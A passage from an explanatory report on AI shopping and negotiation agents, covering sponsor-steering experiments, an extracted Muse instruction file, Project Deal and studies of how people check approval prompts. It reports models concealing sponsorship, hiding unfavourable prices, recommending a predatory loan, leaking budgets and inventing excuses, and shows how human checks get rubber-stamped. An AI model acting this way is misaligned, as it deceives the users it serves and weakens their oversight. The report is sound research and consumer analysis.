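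Kireyev estimated how much more each model would pay for a hotel room with one more point on the ten-point review scale. The calculation divides the coefficient for reviews by the coefficient for price and applies the result to a $250 room. The estimate was $107 for GPT-5.4, $222 for the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini, and $500 for the smallest, GPT-5.4 Nano. The amounts depended on how the researchers posed the question, but the order of the models stayed the same. An operator that switches to a cheaper model in the same family may therefore change which hotels its users get, and possibly what they pay.

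Eleven of the 23 models preferred all five major hotel chains to an otherwise similar independent hotel. Location explained part of this, since the number fell to seven once Kireyev took neighbourhoods into account. Models from the same company were no more alike in their preferences for hotel chains than models from different companies.

These studies used different pages and models, so they don't measure a trend directly. The tendency to pick the first option seems to have weakened in capable models that have time to reason, but it persists in models that are small or have little time to reason. The favoured position is less stable than the bias. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* reports that a model update can change which position the model favours and redistribute sales among products. Models also still differ in their preferences, which matters most when a request leaves many acceptable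 options. The York user asked for a hotel under £180, and an agent that favours expensive hotels can propose one at £175 without breaking any rule the user could check. The latest OpenAI model in PriceBench is GPT-5.4, which was several releases old by December 2026, so the preferences of the newest agents may differ again.

### Shops the agent cannot reach

An agent can only rank products it has access to. In September 2026, Amazon blocked Meta's Muse from shopping on its site after asking Meta to remove Amazon from the assistant. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reported that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency. TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* reported that Amazon also planned to block Google's and OpenAI's agents.

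Amazon also has a commercial reason, since it is developing its own shopping agents and would rather deal with its customers directly. Its absence leaves a large gap in an agent's search. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that about 61 million American consumers start their shopping research with AI, and that 59.7% of the most recent AI-assisted purchases ended on Amazon's website. An agent that searches everywhere except Amazon may truthfully report the best price it found but miss a lower one on Amazon.

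Other retailers took different positions that autumn. Shopify, whose software runs many smaller online shops, welcomed Muse. *Retailers are picking sides on AI shopping agents* (Goswami, 2026) described this contrast as the first sign of battle lines. Muse users can pay at those shops through Shopify's checkout, according to *Meta partners with Shopify to bring Shop Pay checkout to Muse AI* (Albu, 2026). PYMNTS found that the television shopping company QVC lets agents complete purchases, while the fashion group Tapestry sells through Google's AI tools but keeps agents out of its own checkout. In November, Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) still described the industry as divided.

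Walmart has chosen a middle course, letting outside agents offer its products while keeping some control over the process. When a shopper picks a Walmart product in Google's Gemini, Walmart's own agent, Sparky, takes over the basket. *Your AI Shopping Assistant Chooses From What The Store Hands It* (Manic, 2026) reports that Walmart also decides which of its products Muse can choose from, and that neither shoppers nor sellers can see how it ranks them. A Muse user who buys from Walmart is therefore choosing from a shortlist that the agent drew from Walmart's own list. Even a perfectly loyal agent could not correct Walmart's selection, because it never sees the products that Walmart left out.

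Some websites exclude agents by accident. *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* (Parvez, 2026) explains that defences against scrapers, programs that copy a website's contents in bulk, can misidentify a shopping agent as a scraper. A small hotel in York might have a website that blocks agents without the owner knowing.

Partnerships, by contrast, affect coverage by making some sellers easier to reach. Business Quarter's *Meta brings agentic commerce to Britain* (2026) reported that Muse arrived in Britain in November with fourteen retail and travel partners, including Marks & Spencer, Sainsbury's, Argos and easyJet. A launch partnership doesn't by itself exclude other sellers, but it can tilt the result toward partners if buying from them takes one tap and buying elsewhere means leaving the chat.

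Missing information also narrows the choice. Bansal and colleagues point out that a business's website may not list everything it can supply, so customers have to call and ask. If a hotel has double glazing but doesn't mention it, an agent that filters for quiet rooms will probably pass over that hotel. In the simulated market, customers' agents could ask about amenities, and those running on the leading commercial models did better than a simple rule given every price but no information about amenities. An agent can therefore fill some gaps by writing to hotels, provided it doesn't then accept the first reply.

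### Inside one shopping agent

Most operators keep their agents' instructions secret, but some of Muse's appear to have become public. Profound, a company whose software tracks how AI agents treat brands, extracted a file of shopping instructions from Muse on 25 September 2026 and shared it with the publication State of Brand. Rijo (2026) describes its contents in *Meta's shopping agent must fill its top 5 picks with well-known merchants*.

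Under the file's instructions, Muse must save the shopper money and discard products that don't match the request, look poor in quality or fall above or below the normal price range. It must fill the top five places with products from well-known merchants. It also prefers offers direct from brands to offers from resellers. On the open web, it searches no more than three merchants' sites by default and returns at most ten products, while also searching Meta's own catalogue.

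These rules have innocent reasons, since a price far below normal may indicate a fake and a well-known shop is more likely to deliver. But the rules also exclude unusual bargains from unknown sellers, which a patient human shopper hopes to find. A similar rule for hotels could remove a good £60 room in a city where most cost £130 before the user saw it.

Profound also ran 50 shopping requests through one Muse account. On a typical request, Meta's catalogue supplied about 60 products from 30 merchants, and the web search supplied four products from two merchants. Muse then showed six products, usually four from the web and two from the catalogue. Nearly all the web results reached the user, compared with about one in 30 catalogue products. This is some evidence that Muse doesn't simply push Meta's own listings. But users can check out inside the chat only with catalogue products, which gives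 Meta's listings an advantage at purchase.

All of this comes from Profound, a firm that earns money from brands worried about AI agents. The test covered only one retail category, and Profound warns that Meta may have changed the file since September. Neither the file nor the test shows that merchants can pay for a higher ranking.

### How an operator can profit from the choice

Muse's rules matter more because its operator has something to gain from what people buy. Operators can earn money in several ways, and each gives them a different reason to prefer some purchases to others.

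A sales commission is a share of the price, so it gives an operator a reason to favour expensive products and sellers who pay higher rates, as with the Ghent hotels. An operator earns a checkout fee only when the purchase goes through the agent, so the fee rewards it for sending users to shops with a built-in checkout and for encouraging them to buy at all. Advertising lets sellers pay for attention whether or not anyone buys. A subscription creates the weakest conflict of interest, because the user pays the operator and can leave.

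Meta plans to combine two of these in Muse. Mark Zuckerberg told investors he wants the agent to earn money sooner, through transaction fees and subscriptions, according to Sunny K S in *Meta's Muse AI*. Users can't tell from this whether a fee will affect what Muse shows. OpenAI began placing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026 and also sells subscriptions.

Operators may also own services that their agents can recommend. Meta owns Facebook Marketplace, and Amazon is itself a retailer. An operator's investors may have such services too. Amazon and Google have both invested heavily in Anthropic, the company behind Duet, and both would gain if shoppers used their services. An investor's interest is harder to trace than a commission because it isn't tied to a payment for any particular sale.

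An agent can favour its maker's services even when nobody asks it to. *The Quiet Bundling* describes tests in which coding agents had to build a program around an AI model. Given a free choice of model, Claude used Anthropic's software kit more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex used OpenAI's almost always. When the researchers told each agent that the rival's product was better, Codex mostly switched and Claude did not. The cause may be innocent, such as each model having seen more of its maker's documentation in training. Choosing a software kit also differs from choosing a hotel, but the result means that an operator can truthfully deny telling its agent to favour its own products while the agent does so anyway.

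### Telling a model to favour a sponsor

An operator can also write its interest into the agent's instructions. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how 23 models respond to such instructions. Each model acted as a flight-booking assistant for a company that earned extra commission from certain airlines. The instructions encouraged the model to prioritise those airlines but did not strictly require it to. The researchers chose the sponsoring airlines at random in every trial, so a model's bias towards a particular airline could not explain the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning level and type of customer.

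In the basic test, the assistant had to recommend either a cheaper flight or a sponsored one that cost nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials, Qwen 3 Next in 70%, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude Opus 4.5 in 28%. Customers whose messages suggested they were well off got the sponsored recommendation 64% of the time on average, compared with 49% for poorer customers.

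Other tests gave the models subtler ways to favour sponsors. When a customer asked for a ticket from a particular airline that was not a sponsor, Grok 4.1 always mentioned a sponsored alternative, and GPT-5.1 did so about 90% of the time. The models rarely lied about facts, but some praised the sponsored flight more warmly, and Qwen 3 Next concealed an unfavourable price about a quarter of the time. When the sponsored service was harmful, such as a predatory loan, GPT-5.1 still recommended it 71% of the time.

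The models seldom disclosed the sponsorship to customers. GPT-5.1 failed to mention it 89% of the time and Claude Opus 4.5 98% of the time. Wu and colleagues say this omission could break American rules on deceptive advertising if a company deployed such an assistant. Claude Opus 4.5 was also among the models least likely to recommend the more expensive, sponsored flight, so a model that rarely recommends a sponsored option may still fail to disclose the sponsorship when it does. The user would then have no warning of it before approving the booking.

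The travel blog View from the Wing objects in *ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights* that these models did as they were told, which is generally good in an AI system. It adds that the cheapest flight isn't always the best, that wealthier travellers may gladly pay more for a better airline, and that the customers in the study never asked about sponsorship. Above all, the results don't show that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini steer their actual users towards sponsors.

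The last point is right, and it applies to all the laboratory results on sponsorship. The point about obedience is less comforting for users, because if a model readily follows a sentence about preferred airlines, whether it puts the customer first depends on whether the operator writes that sentence. Models also don't all comply equally. The same suggestion moved Grok 4.1 Fast about three times as often as Claude Opus 4.5. Wu and colleagues designed the basic test so that the two flights differed only in price and sponsorship. Real airlines do differ in quality, and a model may have drawn on what it knew about them, but assigning sponsorship at random should even this out over many trials.

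The steering may be fairly easy to defeat. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated four of the experiments on twelve models and found that adding a sentence or two (about thirty tokens) to the user's request, asking for a comparison in a table, removed the preference for sponsored products in every model. The remedy did not apply to the harmful sponsored service. Asking for a table is sensible for the York user too, though the table can compare only the hotels that the agent found and included.

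The e-book experiments described earlier, summarised in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026), tested whether such steering changes what people buy. Among the 2,012 participants, an assistant that promoted sponsored books led many more people to choose them than ordinary placement in search results did. The researchers then offered participants a dollar in exchange for their book, and those whom the assistant had persuaded were not significantly more willing to give it up, so this measure did not show that they were less satisfied. The same paper notes that an operator could also influence people through the questions its agent asks. For example, an agent that asks about breakfast but never about noise could choose a different hotel from one that asks about both. The paper tests this idea only with simulated shoppers, whose behaviour is a poor guide to that of real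 people.

### What outsiders can check

Companies say that payment doesn't affect their results. When OpenAI introduced purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it said that merchants' fees did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. In the same announcement, OpenAI said that when several sellers offered the same product, ChatGPT considered whether each seller offered the new checkout. Both statements can be true, since OpenAI presented the checkout as a convenience for the user, but a seller that pays the fee could still gain from offering it. In January 2026, OpenAI also promised that advertisements would not influence ChatGPT's answers. Both promises predate dots and ChatGPT Wallet.

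Testing such a promise from outside is difficult. In a laboratory, researchers can assign the agent's sponsors at random and measure the effect of sponsorship alone. With a deployed agent, they can only send requests and record the responses. If Muse often recommended Argos, that might be because Argos is a partner, is well known, or had the cheapest kettle. An outsider who doesn't know the commission rates can't separate these explanations, however many requests they send.

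Commercial influence on an agent doesn't always appear as an advertisement. *The Invisible Editorial Layer* (2026) points out that disclosure rules usually assume a visible advert, such as a banner or a marked search result. An agent with a commercial instruction can follow it through the products it chooses and the tone of its descriptions while keeping its usual voice, and a user who reads only one such answer has nothing to compare it with.

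Outsiders can examine the underlying models more easily. Kireyev has released the hotel tasks and the code, so anyone with access to a new model can measure its preferences. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* proposes public dashboards that would report each model's sensitivity to position, price and endorsements. But a deployed agent adds its operator's instructions, catalogue and partners to the model. An auditor could give the same hotels to the bare model and the finished agent and measure how much their choices differ. To find out how much of the difference comes from commissions, the auditor would also need the operator's instructions, its ranking records and its contracts with sellers.

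## What has already been given away when an agent negotiates or books?

An agent often commits its user to something before it pays for anything. In York, the agent had submitted the couple's personal details before it asked them to approve a price. An agent that negotiates can also reveal what the user is prepared to spend, make an offer, hold a reservation, let a competing offer expire or cancel an existing contract. Refusing at the final confirmation protects the user's money but doesn't reverse all of these actions.

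### What a refusal leaves in place

An agent usually gives away personal data first. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which grew out of a workshop with 30 experts, describes an agent that tries to book a restaurant. It gives the user's address to one provider, the booking fails, and it tries another restaurant that the user might have preferred anyway. The first provider still has the address, and because a failed booking never reaches a final confirmation, the user may not learn who received it.

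A user who refuses a booking can't take back an address the agent has already shared. In the UK and the EU, the user can ask a business to erase personal data, and the business must normally tell anyone it shared the data with about the erasure. But the right has exceptions, and the user has to know which businesses to ask. Jenkins and colleagues add that when several agents share a task, one may carry on after the user withdraws consent because the withdrawal hasn't reached it.

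A spending limit is even harder to take back. A seller who learns that a buyer can pay £900 has little reason to accept £700, and still knows the limit after the buyer refuses a price. The York agent does similar damage if it tells the hotel that the couple have already bought their train tickets, because the hotel then knows they are unlikely to stay at home. The user's only remedy is to start again with a seller who doesn't have this information.

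In English law, a buyer can generally withdraw an offer if the withdrawal reaches the seller before the seller accepts. But a seller's software can accept within a second, and a user who then presses "refuse" on the confirmation screen may be breaking a contract rather than declining one.

Many hotels let guests cancel free of charge up to a deadline. If an agent holds a room and the user rejects the proposal or misses the notification, the agent has to release the room by then, or the hotel may charge for a no-show. If the booking requires a deposit or has a non-refundable rate, the agent has already made a purchase by holding the room.

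Letting a rival offer lapse requires no payment at the time, so an agent may well not report it. The user can't revive that offer by refusing the one the agent pursued instead. An agent can also end an offer by haggling over it. In the 1840 English case Hyde v Wrench, a seller offered a farm for £1,000 and the buyer replied with £950. When the seller refused, the buyer tried to accept the original £1,000, but the court held that his counter-offer had ended it. A seller may offer the original price again to an agent that has tried for a discount, but doesn't have to.

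Cancelling an old contract can do the most harm. The law firm Bristows gives the example of an agent that watches car insurers' prices and automatically moves its user to a better policy. If such an agent cancels the old policy first and the user then rejects the new one, the user has no cover, and the old insurer may not offer the same price again.

A cancellation can also weaken the user's veto. If the agent in Ghent cancels the refundable room its user already held and then proposes hotel C, the user's only alternative is their own search, worth 5 euros, so they will approve C.

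### A price within budget

Suppose a user wants a second-hand electric bicycle and tells the agent to pay no more than £900, which is what the bicycle is worth to them. The seller would accept as little as £600, but only the seller knows this. Any price in between leaves both better off than no sale. Their combined gain is always £300, and the price determines how they split it.

| Price | Within the £900 limit? | User's gain | Seller's gain |
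|---|---|---|---|
| £620 | Yes | £280 | £20 |
| £750 | Yes | £150 | £150 |
| £880 | Yes | £20 | £280 |
| £920 | No | −£20 | £320 |

The agent returns with a price of £880. The confirmation screen shows the bicycle, the seller and the total, perhaps with a note that the price is £20 under the limit. The user is right to approve, since a gain of £20 is better than nothing. But the user can't see that an even split would have been £750, because that figure depends on the seller's minimum. A budget check would reject £920 but accept £620 and £880 equally.

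Reading the whole conversation would help a little, because it would show whether the agent gave away the limit in its first message or took the first price the seller named. But it wouldn't reveal the £600 unless the seller's side had been careless too and disclosed it.

Neither side is entitled to an even split, and a buyer with a good alternative can often get a better price. Suppose another seller offers an equivalent bicycle for £700. The user now has no reason to pay the first seller more than that, so the bargaining range is £600 to £700 and an even split is £650. If the agent lets the second offer expire while it haggles, the upper end returns to £900 and the even split rises to £750. The delay has cost the user £100, though both prices would pass the budget check.

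A user who suspects a bad deal can refuse the £880 price and send the agent back to negotiate. But the seller has already seen the agent agree to £880 and may reasonably expect it to agree again.

### Agents that bargain with other agents

Experiments have found agents losing money in much the same way. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models bargain over real electronic devices, vehicles and properties. Each model played both buyer and seller against every model, including itself. Each pairing negotiated over 50 products, with five buyer budgets for each product, from 20% below the seller's cost to 20% above the retail price. This made about 20,000 negotiations, each of up to 30 rounds. Both sides saw the retail price, but only the seller saw the wholesale cost, which another model had estimated. The buyer's instructions were to get the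 lowest price possible, refuse anything over budget and avoid revealing the budget unless necessary.

Buyer agents using Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, exceeded their budgets in about 12% of cases, and those using GPT-3.5 did so in about 6%. The rate was between 2% and 3% for GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and below 1% for GPT-4o-mini. This happened only when the budget was below the retail price. A final check against the budget would catch these purchases unless the agent had already made a binding agreement.

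The same check would miss the overpayments that Zhu and colleagues found among buyers with generous budgets. Several models paid more than the retail price even though they had that information. In the conversations the researchers read, the overpayment often began when the seller asked for the buyer's budget. The buyer revealed it despite its instructions, the seller quoted a price based on it, and the buyer accepted. GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek models did not overpay in this way.

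Buyers with larger budgets also tended to accept the seller's price as soon as it fell below their limit. The average discount was almost nine percentage points smaller with the loosest budgets than with the tightest. Part of that gap comes from the study design, since a buyer whose budget is below the retail price can only buy at a discount. Still, a user who sets a high limit so that the agent won't come back with questions may pay a higher price.

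Zhu and colleagues measured the cost of a weak agent in 39 cases where every pairing they compared had reached a deal. Compared with deals in which DeepSeek-R1 acted for both sides, buyers using one of three weaker models paid 1% to 2% more, while sellers using weaker models took in 7% to 14% less. The average sale was worth about $1.4 million because the products included property, so these percentages mostly reflect expensive items.

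The seller's model generally affected the discount more than the buyer's did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the best and worst buyers obtained discounts only 2.6 percentage points apart. When GPT-3.5 was the buyer, switching the seller's model changed the discount by 14.9 points. A consumer who pays for a better agent may therefore gain less than a shop that does the same.

### Project Deal

In those simulations, nobody owned the goods or was affected by the result. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a market in which people traded their own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees in the company's San Francisco office each received a $100 budget. Claude interviewed them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices and in what style. Their agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals in Slack, the office messaging system, without going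 back to the employees for approval.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Employees afterwards exchanged the goods from only one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

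In the mixed runs, people with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The buyer's saving was roughly an eighth of the average price, which was about $20. The same seller sold the same buyer a broken folding bicycle for $65 when Opus was selling and for $38 when Haiku was. In the $65 sale, the buyer's agent said in its opening post that it had up to $100 to spend. The seller's agent asked for $75, the buyer's agent offered $55, and they settled in between. One sale isn't enough to tell whether revealing the limit raised the price.

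The participants hardly noticed the difference. Anthropic showed them the results of all four runs without telling them which model had represented them in each. On a seven-point scale where four meant fair to both sides, they gave deals made by Opus an average of 4.05 and deals made by Haiku 4.06. Twenty-eight people had used Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other. Seventeen preferred Opus's results and eleven preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be chance, though the group was also too small to rule out a modest preference for Opus. These participants could at least compare runs, whereas a user asked for final confirmation sees only one price.

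People also could not make up for a weaker model by telling it to bargain hard. Aggressive instructions had no significant effect on whether an item sold, on the seller's price once Anthropic adjusted for higher asking prices, or on what buyers paid. Anthropic acknowledges that Imas, Lee and Misra (2025) did find that people's instructions affected how well their agents performed.

The participants were volunteers from an AI company trading cheap goods with colleagues, and few had much reason to bargain hard. Negotiating with a company's sales agent could go worse for the user. Newer models have replaced those in both experiments and may reveal fewer limits, but sellers can use the newer models too.

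### When an agent's offer binds its user

Ordinary agency law lets one person, the principal, authorise another to make contracts for them. An agent who acts within that authority binds the principal. The authority can be actual, as when a buyer tells an agent to spend up to £900 on a bicycle. It can also be apparent, when the principal's own words or conduct led the seller to reasonably believe that the agent had authority. A private limit generally doesn't protect the principal from a seller who had no reason to know about it. A principal can also ratify an unauthorised deal by adopting it afterwards. If an agent exceeds its instructions, the user's approval at the final confirmation may ratify the deal.

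Strictly speaking, these rules apply to human and corporate agents. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report for the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), notes that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be sued. A seller can seek compensation from a human agent who falsely claimed authority, but not from software. According to Bristows, it is still unclear whether a consumer has some kind of agency relationship with an AI agent or its developer. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority left that question aside in its March 2026 guidance and raised no concern about the validity of contracts that AI agents make.

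Courts can reach much the same result without calling the software an agent in the legal sense, by treating messages sent by a program the user set up as the user's own. In the United States, the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which almost every state has adopted, provides that electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed their actions or the terms. The federal E-Sign Act likewise accepts such contracts if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

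English courts generally judge an agreement by how a reasonable person in the other side's position would have understood it. If the agent writes "We'll take it at £880" from the user's email account, the seller can fairly assume that the user has agreed. If the agent instead writes "£880, subject to my user's approval", there is no contract until the user approves. The user may see the same confirmation screen in both cases, but clearly still has the right to refuse only in the second.

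A mistake by the agent doesn't necessarily release the user. Under English law, a seller who knows that an offer contains a slip, such as £9,000 for a £900 bicycle, can't hold the buyer to it. But a buyer who pays £880 when £750 was possible is still bound. Buyers of goods from an online business in the UK or the EU usually have 14 days to cancel, but this right doesn't cover private sellers or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. The York couple would depend on the hotel's cancellation terms.

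An agent can also cause trouble by what it tells the other side. In Project Deal, one agent explained a slow reply by inventing a recent house move. That was harmless in a conversation about spending a day with a colleague's dog, but a false statement about a bicycle's condition could let the buyer cancel the sale or claim damages from the seller.

### What the Mills Review says about undoing decisions

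Sheldon Mills led a review of AI in banking, insurance and other retail financial services for the FCA, published in July 2026. Bristows reports that he warned consumers may find it hard to reverse decisions an agent made without human checkpoints. Mills uses reversibility as one test of where a person should keep control. He expects firms to automate routine, easily reversed tasks, and calls for stronger controls where an action involves a lot of money or matters greatly to the customer. By that test, cancelling an insurance policy needs more control than holding a hotel room free of charge, although neither requires a payment.

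Mills also explains why decisions may be difficult to undo. An agent that manages someone's money continuously may make thousands of small decisions, and the customer may lose out before noticing anything. Consent given once at the start may not be enough. To challenge a decision, the customer has to recognise that something went wrong and have a clear way to complain, and the firm needs records of what happened and an explanation of the outcome. If several companies handled the transaction, the customer may not know which is responsible.

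Unclear liability can also bring back the interruptions that agents are supposed to spare users. Mills expects that a financial firm will itself ask the customer to confirm every step if it can't tell who would bear a loss caused by another company's agent. His recommendations include verifiable and revocable mandates, but the FCA decides whether to adopt them.

### The case for letting the agent negotiate alone

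Stopping for approval has drawbacks too, since it takes up the user's time. If both owners in Project Deal had needed to approve every sale, the 186 deals would have required 372 approvals, plus any for offers that came to nothing. Most of the volunteers said they would take part again, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. Anthropic suggests that agents may create value by making trading easier, so that people make deals they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. For a $12 item, a few minutes of each owner's attention could easily be worth more than the money lost to a slightly worse price.

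Speed matters most when others want the same thing. An agent that has to wait for its user to leave a meeting may lose the last room at a good rate to one that can accept immediately. In a simulated market built by Microsoft researchers, customers' agents strongly favoured whichever business replied first. A seller's agent with the same habit would favour buyers' agents that can accept without asking their users.

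An agent with authority to close a deal can also make more credible offers. A seller who drops the price to £700 wants to know that the buyer will pay it. If the agent always has to check with its user, the seller risks lowering the price only to get another request. The seller may therefore save the best price for someone who can commit.

Needing approval can help a buyer, though. Car buyers who say they must ask their spouse have a polite reason not to raise their offer, and an agent can use the same tactic by truthfully saying it isn't authorised to go above £750. This works only if the seller believes the agent and doesn't wait for the user to approve a higher limit.

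The third advantage is that the agent can shield its user from pressure. Many people dislike haggling, and one Project Deal volunteer worried about how colleagues would see him if he bargained hard. If an agent asks for approval at every counter-offer, the user hears each deadline and each claim that another buyer is waiting, which an agent working alone can leave out. Mills similarly suggests that an independent agent could protect consumers by filtering manipulative prompts and counteracting consumers' biases. Some agents give in to pressure too, as did the buyers in the experiment by Zhu and colleagues that revealed their budgets when asked.

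Asking users to approve every decision would probably fail. Jenkins and colleagues point to cookie banners, which people have learned to click through without considering what they are agreeing to. But there is a stronger case for letting agents haggle without interruption than for letting them commit without approval. Project Deal's agents could have negotiated just as freely and asked their owners once before closing each deal. One employee's agent bought him a snowboard identical to one he already owned, a mistake he would probably have noticed immediately if asked.

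## How closely do people check what an agent asks them to approve?

A question about the second snowboard would have helped its buyer only if he had read it. Even an operator that makes its agent ask can't make the user read the question. People say they value being asked, and experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested how carefully they check what they're asked to approve.

### What people say they want

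Sandle (2026), in *Consumers want AI to help them shop*, reported in November that European consumers seem comfortable taking advice from AI, but that most are not ready to give an agent control of their money. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* cites estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers already use generative AI to research and compare products.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 35 people in the United States, none from the software industry, write rules for a simulated assistant before it started work. They could let it act, make it ask first or forbid it to act in each of four areas: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. For spending, 31 chose to make it ask first. The four areas didn't cover where the assistant searched or which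 options it discarded, and the assistant took any action outside them automatically.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm tried a web agent built by Microsoft. Nine imagined using such an agent to gather information for them to review. One wanted it to "curate all the information" as a co-pilot, with the participant as the pilot. People who divide the work this way still control the payment, but the agent chooses which options they see.

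### What an approval rate can't show

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, accept most of its permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the share at 93%, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put it at 97% by August 2026. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve prompts by reflex, though it also says most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

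If most requests deserve approval, a careful user will approve most of them. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests and 30 are bad. A user who refuses exactly those 30 approves 97% of the requests. A user who refuses four of the bad ones and 26 harmless ones also approves 97%, but lets 26 bad actions through.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work. But people may reject a plan because they want the work done differently, so the figure doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully than other approval requests. Anthropic's figures also show that many users turn off some or all permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permissions altogether, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

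*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without prompts, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds in a session. In 31, the prompt showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often prompts fail. They do suggest that approval fatigue comes from both the number of requests and the difficulty of understanding them.

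To measure how closely people check, researchers have to plant bad proposals and count how many of them people catch. They should also count the good proposals that people refuse, because someone who refuses everything will catch every bad one.

### What people catch

Anthropic commissioned the largest such test, with 1,053 paid testers working on coding tasks in a practice environment. Once in each session, a permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, so the danger was usually recognisable. About 17% of testers refused the command when it appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

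That decline is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late results come from different people. Those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. The testers also had no projects of their own at risk, and Anthropic published the results to explain why it was making the automated check the default.

Yan's experiment is closer to everyday use. Besides the 35 rule-writers, 34 people supervised the same simulated day of email, travel and purchases and had to approve or deny all 18 of the assistant's actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required. Participants approved 40.3% of these, even though the prompts described every action in plain language, including any price. Twelve of the 34 let the assistant add $12 of travel insurance, and eleven let it buy a $25 airport lounge pass.

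Some of these approvals were surely deliberate. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm the flight, which few people would mind. Without that call, the approval rate falls to 32%. Nobody was spending real money, and a traveller may decide they want a lounge once it is offered. But the rule-writers' answers are harder to explain this way. Before the simulated day began, they had said which of several actions the assistant should never take. When it later asked permission to take those actions, they approved 24 of the 56 requests.

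People using a real web agent missed errors that changed the answer. In one task, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked participants to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it, which only three of the participants noticed.

People can also do a lot of checking and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people with at least basic programming skills worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code that passed the automatic tests. They fixed the fault in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at four or five out of five. In nearly all 71 cases, they did some checking beyond the compulsory tests, but often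 it could not have exposed the fault. For example, one program ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal this, but running the supplied example again might not.

These experiments don't yield a single detection rate because their tasks differed, from refusing one odd command among dozens to spending ten minutes on a piece of code. But in all of them, people who could have stopped a bad result often let it through.

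### Why attention slips

Psychologists studied this problem in automated systems long before AI agents existed. Dissanayake and colleagues summarise two of their findings: people monitor a system less when it is usually reliable, and they tend to accept its recommendations instead of looking for information themselves, which is called automation bias. Both tendencies can be sensible up to a point, as in Aghion and Tirole's model.

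The coding experiment hints that trust may return quickly after an agent fails. When a hidden fault came directly after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When the agent had completed one task correctly in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. A shopping agent that makes one mistake a month would complete many more tasks correctly between mistakes.

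People also tend to keep a default, an option already selected for them, because changing it takes effort and the selection can look like advice. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested 22 people on mock websites containing dark patterns, designs that manipulate visitors. When participants worked alone, they avoided the harm from a bad default, such as a ticked box agreeing to share their data, only a third of the time. An agent's proposal has much the same advantage as a default. The York user can accept the hotel with one tap, but refusing it means more searching.

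Fatigue makes this worse but probably isn't the whole explanation. Yan's participants made only 18 decisions, averaging about eight seconds each, and still approved many actions that nobody had asked for.

### A wrong date and a missing hotel

In one of Zhou and colleagues' trials, an AI travel agent's activity list recorded a click on 4 July, but the screenshot showed 9 July. This kind of error is visible in the final confirmation, so the difficulty is getting users to check it.

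Even users who check find it hard to judge whether the agent has chosen well. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study missed an error in five of 40 early trials, and two of those five were hotel bookings. The agent sometimes chose a hotel that cost slightly more but had better transport links, and it wasn't clear whether that was an error.

The e-book experiments in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* measured how well people recognise a biased selection. A fifth of the books, chosen at random, were sponsored. Participants who noticed a bias named the books they thought were favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. When the assistant merely showed sponsored books first, the average score was 3.6%. But this ordering had little effect on what people chose, so there was little bias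 to notice.

When the assistant actively promoted the sponsored books, 61.2% of participants chose one, about three times the rate expected by chance. The detection score rose only to 17.9%. Most participants hadn't noticed any steering, but the 22% who had were usually right about the books they named. When the researchers told the assistant to hide its intentions, 40.7% still chose a sponsored book, and the detection score fell to 9.5%.

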